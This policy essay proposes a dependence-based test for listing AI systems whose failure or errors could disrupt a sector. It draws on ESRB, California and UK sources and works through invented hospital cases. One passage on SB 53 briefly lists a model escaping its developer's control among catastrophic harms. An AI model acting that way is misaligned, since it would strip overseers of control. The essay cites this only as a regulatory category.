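The European Systemic Risk Board monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report by its scientific advisers, compares 11 features of AI with five established sources of systemic risk, including shared exposures, connections between institutions and a lack of substitutes. Difficulty in monitoring AI systems contributes to all five. The concentration of AI in a few companies and the use of similar models each contribute to four. The comparison shows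 whether a feature adds to a risk but not by how much, so it can't be used to rank suppliers.

Cecchetti and colleagues add that traditional stress tests, which look at lending between banks, would not capture a flaw in a shared model well, because two banks can use the same model without owing each other anything. They also warn that banks' exposure to a shared model may run through "clients of clients of clients", where neither the banks nor their supervisors can fully see it.

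The report's example of a lack of substitutes shows the limits of that criterion. In July 2024 (the report gives 2025), a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers around the world, and each one needed repair by hand. But CrowdStrike had competitors that many of its customers could have chosen. The damage was severe because the update reached so many computers before anyone could react. A test that required customers to have no easy alternative might have missed such a supplier.

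Cecchetti and colleagues conclude that regulating AI providers is outside the remit of the EU authorities responsible for the stability of the whole financial system, because the providers are not financial institutions and most are based outside the EU. DORA offers a partial way around this, since it lets the supervisory authorities oversee the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google as suppliers, even though those companies are not financial institutions either. Their proposals are mostly aimed at the financial sector, and include adjusting banks' capital and liquidity requirements, strengthening the mechanisms that halt trading when prices fall sharply, and labelling financial products that use AI. These measures could limit the damage from a faulty model, but they would not identify which model the banks shared.

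The report also suggests why the EU's first list may have left out AI developers. In a spring 2023 survey of 85 EU banks, most were not using AI or planning to do so soon, and very few reported using language models. Cecchetti and colleagues caution that these figures were already out of date in autumn 2025, and the number of banks that rely on each developer has probably grown since.

More complete registers would help supervisors find banks that share a supplier, but would not reveal the risk from similar models built by different suppliers. If three banks used models from three different developers, and all three models misjudged the same kind of loan, the registers would show three suppliers, each with a third of the customers, and the banks would look well diversified even though they shared the same weakness.

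## Building a selection test for AI systems

Outside finance, no single authority can make every organisation in a chain list its suppliers. A wider test therefore has to work one sector at a time and produce results that authorities can compare.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request, sorts possible thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer (such as its staff or revenue), the resources used to build the model (such as computation), the model's test results, or its impact after release. The report recommends choosing the kind that fits the aim of the rule. If the aim is to stop one fault from disrupting many services, the authority should measure impact. Nobody can measure a model's impact until people use it, which is too late to influence its training. But the delay does little harm here, because duties such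 as notice before an update matter only once other systems rely on the model.

### Ranking one firm's AI dependencies

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives firms a method for ranking the AI they rely on. The method is meant for UK financial firms, which must already identify their important services and set a limit on how much disruption each can tolerate. For each service, the firm lists every AI component involved, including those inside purchased products, and rates each one on two scales.

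Criticality is how much the service would suffer if the component failed. Substitutability has three classes. A component is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort and in acceptable time. It is "degradable" if the service could fall back on something simpler, such as a manual process, and stay within its limit. It is "irreducible" if the firm has no workable fallback. The two ratings place the component in one of four tiers:

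| Tier | Component | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical, irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | Critical, degradable or substitutable | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Not critical, irreducible | Watch for its use spreading into critical services |
| 4 | Not critical, substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

In one of Shelby's examples, a firm uses a language model to answer customers' first questions and keeps a contact centre that could take over, which puts the model in Tier 2. If the firm then cuts the centre's staff, the model moves towards Tier 1, even though the model itself has not changed. In another example, a firm replaces its rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. If it has scrapped the old rules and has no other way to do the job, the model belongs in Tier 1. Shelby accepts a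 fallback only if the people who would take over are on the staff, still know how to do the work, and practise it.

### From one firm to a whole sector

An authority can't rely on adding up the firms' ratings. Suppose 40 banks each send 2 million fraud checks an hour to the same model, and each has a contract with the same rival as a backup. Every bank truthfully rates the model as substitutable. But the rival has spare capacity for only 20 million checks an hour, enough for ten banks. If the first model fails for all 40 banks, 30 of them have no substitute. The authority has to check whether the customers could all switch at once, which no bank can work out from its own records.

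Criticality can change in the same way. A hospital's scheduling system becomes more critical if the nearby hospitals that would take its patients use the same one. Firms also judge by different standards. One hospital might say it can manage without billing codes for three weeks and another for three days, although their finances are similar. The authority should set one time limit for each function and ask firms for evidence of their last rehearsal of working without the system.

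A second supplier doesn't protect a firm from silent changes, so Shelby recommends that firms set limits for wrong answers as well as outages, and decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat it as failed. He acknowledges that this is hard when an outside supplier can change the model without notice. He also says that how firms' own ratings relate to the risk to the whole sector is an open problem. The test below is one way to approach that problem. It measures exposure to outages and exposure to errors separately.

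### The parts of the test

The authority should list a provider together with a named service. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating companies instead of models, because models change quickly and future ones may keep learning after release. This is a good reason to place the duties on a company, but hospitals' dependence on one of its models doesn't justify supervising its photo editor. The authority should treat later versions as the same service, so that an update doesn't remove it from the list.

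The authority also has to define the sector in which it measures a system's share. A sensible choice is a group of organisations that can take over each other's work. Three hospitals may be a tiny part of a country's health service, but if they provide all the emergency care in a region, a system that all three use has a 100 percent share of that sector.

The authority first filters systems by the share of the sector's work done by organisations that use the upstream system for a critical function, and keeps every system with at least 5 percent. The final threshold is 10 percent. A system can't disrupt more of a sector than the part that uses it, so with complete data a 10 percent filter would miss no system that meets the final threshold. The 5 percent filter allows for registers that omit up to half of the dependents.

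**The second look.** For each remaining system, the authority calculates two exposures with the same formula:

exposure = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here w is each organisation's share of the sector's work. For outage exposure, x is 1 if the organisation's critical function would stop for longer than its limit when the system failed for everyone at once, and 0 otherwise. For error exposure, x is 1 if the organisation acts on the system's answers without an independent check, and 0 otherwise. The authority lists the system if either figure reaches 10 percent, a threshold taken from the EU's financial rules. No calculation shows that 10 is better than 8 or 15, and an authority might choose a lower figure for emergency care than for billing. Error exposure is a crude measure because it treats a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases the same as one that is wrong once in ten.

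A hospital counts as an indirect dependent of the language model behind its AI scribe, even though it has no contract with the model's provider. For outages, the authority follows the chain of dependents until it reaches an organisation that would lose less than a tenth of its function. For errors, it follows the chain until somebody checks the answers against independent evidence.

During the negotiations on the AI Act, Bommasani, writing for Stanford CRFM (2023), proposed that anyone registering a high-risk AI system in the EU's public database should have to declare the general-purpose models it depends on. He compared these declarations to citations in scientific papers. An authority could then rank models by the number of high-risk systems that rely on them, or by how many kinds of high-risk use those systems cover. Each organisation would declare only its own sources and the authority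 would join the declarations, so none of them needs to see the whole chain. For example, the hospital would name its scribe, and the scribe company would name its model. The test also needs the same declarations for scoring tools and other narrow systems, declarations from insurers about the AI-written data they receive, and the confidentiality safeguards described earlier.

Another advantage of declarations from dependents is that the supplier doesn't decide whether the rule applies to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes an earlier AI rule in New York that left this decision to the regulated companies, and warns that such a rule can fail because hardly any companies declare themselves covered.

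A yearly review would match California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models that requires officials to recommend each year whether to update its definitions. But an AI supplier's position can change a lot in a year, and a UK designation takes about six more months. The authority should also review a system early if its share doubles, a rival leaves the market, or its provider changes owner.

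**Exit.** UK financial regulators periodically check whether designated suppliers still meet the criteria, according to EIN Presswire's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). With a single threshold for joining and leaving the list, a supplier that moves between 9 and 11 percent would go on and off it every year, so a listed system should leave only after both exposures have stayed below 7 percent for two reviews. The rule also gives providers a reason to help their customers set up a rival as a backup, since this can lower the provider's outage exposure.

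### Three cases

The cases below are invented. They use one country with 1,000 hospitals of equal size, so each hospital adds 0.1 percent to an exposure.

**A frontier model behind 5,000 applications.** A large company with revenue of $20 billion trained this language model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. About 4,700 of the applications do things such as drafting marketing text, which no authority treats as critical. The other 300 include medical scribes that serve 400 hospitals, so the model easily passes the first filter. If it went offline, the scribes in 300 of these hospitals could switch within their limit to rival models, which have room for all of them. Another 40 hospitals could write notes by hand for as long as necessary, and 60 have no fallback that works. Outage exposure is 6 percent, below the threshold. But only 120 of the 400 hospitals compare notes with recordings. The other 280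 rely on a busy clinician's signature, so error exposure is 28 percent, and the authority lists the model for errors only.

This result depends on the rivals' spare capacity. If the rivals had room for only 150 of the 300 hospitals that planned to switch, 210 hospitals would be without notes, and the model would also be on the list for outages.

**A small medical-coding classifier.** A company with 30 employees and revenue of $12 million sells a tool that assigns billing codes. The tool has no rival, and 600 hospitals use it, 60 percent of the total. They can postpone their bills for two weeks before they run short of money. Only 90 have kept enough human coders to do the work themselves, so outage exposure is 510 hospitals, or 51 percent of the total. Independent auditors check a sample of codes at 100 of the hospitals. The other 500 don't check them, so error exposure is 50 percent of the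 total. The tool qualifies on both measures.

The insurance authority would run its own calculation for the same tool. Late claims cost an insurer little, so the tool's outage exposure in insurance would be close to zero. Its error exposure could be high, because insurers pay based on codes that they mostly can't check against the medical notes.

A retailer with revenue of $50 billion released the weights of an embedding model for anyone to download, and it does not know who uses the model. The authority asks a random sample of 200 hospitals to search their software for the model's name and the hashes of its files. They find it in 24 hospitals, or 12 percent, and the share among all hospitals is probably between 8 and 16 percent. The model passes the filter. Outage exposure is zero, because the hospitals' copies would keep working if the retailer disappeared. In 18 of the 24 hospitals, the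 model finds passages in patient records for staff who don't check whether it has missed any. Error exposure is therefore 9 percent, with a range of about 5 to 13 percent.

The sample can't settle whether the model reaches 10 percent. Searching all 1,000 hospitals would remove the sampling error but would still miss copies hidden inside suppliers' products, so the true figure is more likely to be above the estimate than below it. Kolt and colleagues give a reason to act anyway. When a fault can spread through connected systems, the harm from waiting can multiply, while the burden of acting early usually grows in proportion to what the authority does. A provisional listing that only sets up a way to warn hospitals would impose very little burden.

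### Selection by computation, revenue or users

The table applies other criteria to the same three systems.

| Criterion | Frontier model | Coding classifier | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation above 10²⁵ operations (EU AI Act) | Selected | Not selected | Not selected |
| Company revenue above $500 million, on its own | Selected | Not selected | Selected |
| Both revenue above $500 million and computation above 10²⁶ operations (SB 53) | Selected | Not selected | Not selected |
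| At least 10,000 business users (one of the EU's factors) | Not reached with 5,000 applications | Not reached with 600 hospitals | Unknown |
| Dependence test | Listed for errors | Listed for outages and errors | Provisional |

A test based on computation would select the frontier model even if no hospital, or anyone else, had built anything on it. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the main advantages of computation are that developers know how to measure it, can estimate it before training starts, and may be unable to hide it from whoever runs the computers. The report still advises against using it alone, and suggests that it may work best as an easy first filter. Computation would be a bad first filter for dependence, because it would remove the coding classifier.

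*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that computation and cost thresholds may be the only workable substitutes until governments can evaluate the risks of AI systems well, and that a rule requiring only registration does little harm if it catches too many systems. This is a fair defence of registration, but it is weaker for duties that cost more, and a register of expensive models would still omit the classifier. Outsiders may also be unable to check the computation and cost figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own reports, without a technical means of confirming them.

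SB 53 uses a revenue threshold as well as a computation threshold. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and lawmakers raised it to address opponents' concerns. The revenue threshold therefore reflects a view about which companies can bear the burden, which is reasonable for a law to consider but doesn't measure risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that thresholds based on company size can miss small firms with influential models and include big firms that are only trying out AI, like the retailer in the table.

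SB 53 is a poor test of dependence because it addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, committing a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If the classifier assigned $2 billion worth of wrong codes by mistake, the law would hardly apply. A state could keep SB 53 and add a separate dependence test.

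### Duties that match the reason for listing

Listing a system for errors should bring different duties from listing it for outages. For errors, the most useful duty is to give customers notice before a change, with access to the old and new versions at the same time. In the earlier example, a hospital that audited 50 codes a week needed about ten weeks to be fairly sure that its error rate had doubled from 2 to 4 percent. With both versions available, it could run 1,000 saved cases through each in a day and expect about 20 errors from the old version and 40 from the new one. Thirty days' notice would leave time to complain or prepare. The provider should also keep the old version available for several months, so that customers can go back to it and investigators can trace a fault. Urgent security fixes need an exception, but the provider should explain them to customers within a day.

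Incident contacts are useful for both kinds of listing. The authority can use the joined declarations to send warnings beyond the provider's direct customers. The frontier model's provider would send one warning to the authority, which would forward it to all 400 hospitals, including those that have never heard of the provider. This makes it easier to protect confidentiality, because the provider never sees the list.

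To prepare for outages, the provider needs a continuity plan and the customers need a fallback they have rehearsed. The UK's rules for critical suppliers to the financial sector are a useful model. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists scenario tests, self-assessments, reviews by outside experts, and incident reports among their requirements. The classifier company could also deposit a working copy of its tool and instructions with a third party, which would release them to the hospitals if the company failed. Depositing a copy of the frontier model would be a bad idea, since every extra copy of a very capable model gives thieves another target.

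No supplier can test for errors it shares with its competitors, so the authority has to do it. It could collect several hundred difficult cases from hospitals, run them through the frontier model and competing models, and count how often they make the same mistake. If the models mostly fail on the same cases, hospitals that switch models will still have the problem, and the authority should put more effort into human checks. The classifier has no competitor, but the authority could compare it with experienced human coders.

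### Objections

Compliance could be a heavy burden on a small supplier. If it cost the classifier company $600,000 a year, it would take 5 percent of the company's revenue. Split among 600 hospitals, that is $1,000 each, which is little compared with the cost of two weeks without billing. The hospitals benefit from the duties, so the authority could let the company charge them for compliance. The authority can also keep the duties narrow. A&O Shearman's *UK Regulators Finalize Rules on Critical Third Parties* notes that the UK applied five of its six basic rules for critical suppliers only to their systemic services.

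Costs of this kind can also protect large companies. A big provider can spread them over many products, and customers may treat a place on the list as a sign of quality. The FCA tries to prevent that misunderstanding by stating that designation is not the same as authorisation. Some duties help rivals instead, since a provider that has to help its customers prepare a backup makes it easier for a rival to win them. A small company might still stop growing at 9 percent of hospitals to stay off the list. The authority could reduce this risk by phasing in the more expensive duties over two or three years.

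A supplier might try to avoid the test by splitting its product. The classifier company could sell the same model under 15 names, each to 4 percent of hospitals, so that every product falls below the first filter. The authority should therefore count together all products that share a model or an owner, much as SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue. File hashes and fingerprint tests can expose some disguised copies. Suppliers also have little control over the declarations, because the hospitals make them.

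False comfort is harder to prevent, because a hospital may conclude that an unlisted system is safe or that a listed one no longer needs checking. UK regulators have tried to avoid the second mistake by keeping banks responsible for their own suppliers, and Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* advises firms not to treat designation as a substitute for their own checks. For unlisted systems, the authority should publish whether it found a system below the threshold, could not decide, or never assessed it. A blank entry for the embedding model would be misleading. The entry should read "undecided, at least 8 percent of hospitals probably use it", so that hospitals know to search their own software.

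People who worry most about dangerous capabilities may object that a dependence list would take staff and attention away from them. That would happen mainly with frontier models, where both jobs need people who understand the models. Health officials could supervise a coding classifier without knowing anything about cyberattacks. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, doubt that financial regulators have enough expertise to find the risks that many firms share, and suggest that the law might require the major AI providers to do the analysis. The providers have the experts, but they would be assessing their own importance, so the authority would need at least enough staff to check their work. If it could afford only one team, it would be hard to justify giving billing errors priority over a model that can break into hospital networks.

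Reed and colleagues also point out that many suppliers are foreign, and that their governments may object to the rules. If every country applies its own rules to the same provider, those rules may conflict. They think this is manageable in finance, where countries already coordinate closely, but not in fields such as online content, where national approaches differ widely. Health care may be more like online content. Authorities could limit the problem by accepting each other's tests and agreeing on one notice period, so that a provider doesn't have to follow 30 different schedules for one update.

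Finally, an open-weight model may have nobody to supervise. The retailer can't notify users it doesn't know or make them install a corrected version, though it also can't silently change their copies. Companies that host the model or build it into products can be required to declare it and pass on warnings instead. Somebody would still have to investigate faults and publish corrections, and if the retailer lost interest, the authority might have to pay a university or a hospital association to do it. Hospitals whose suppliers never declared the model would not receive the warnings.
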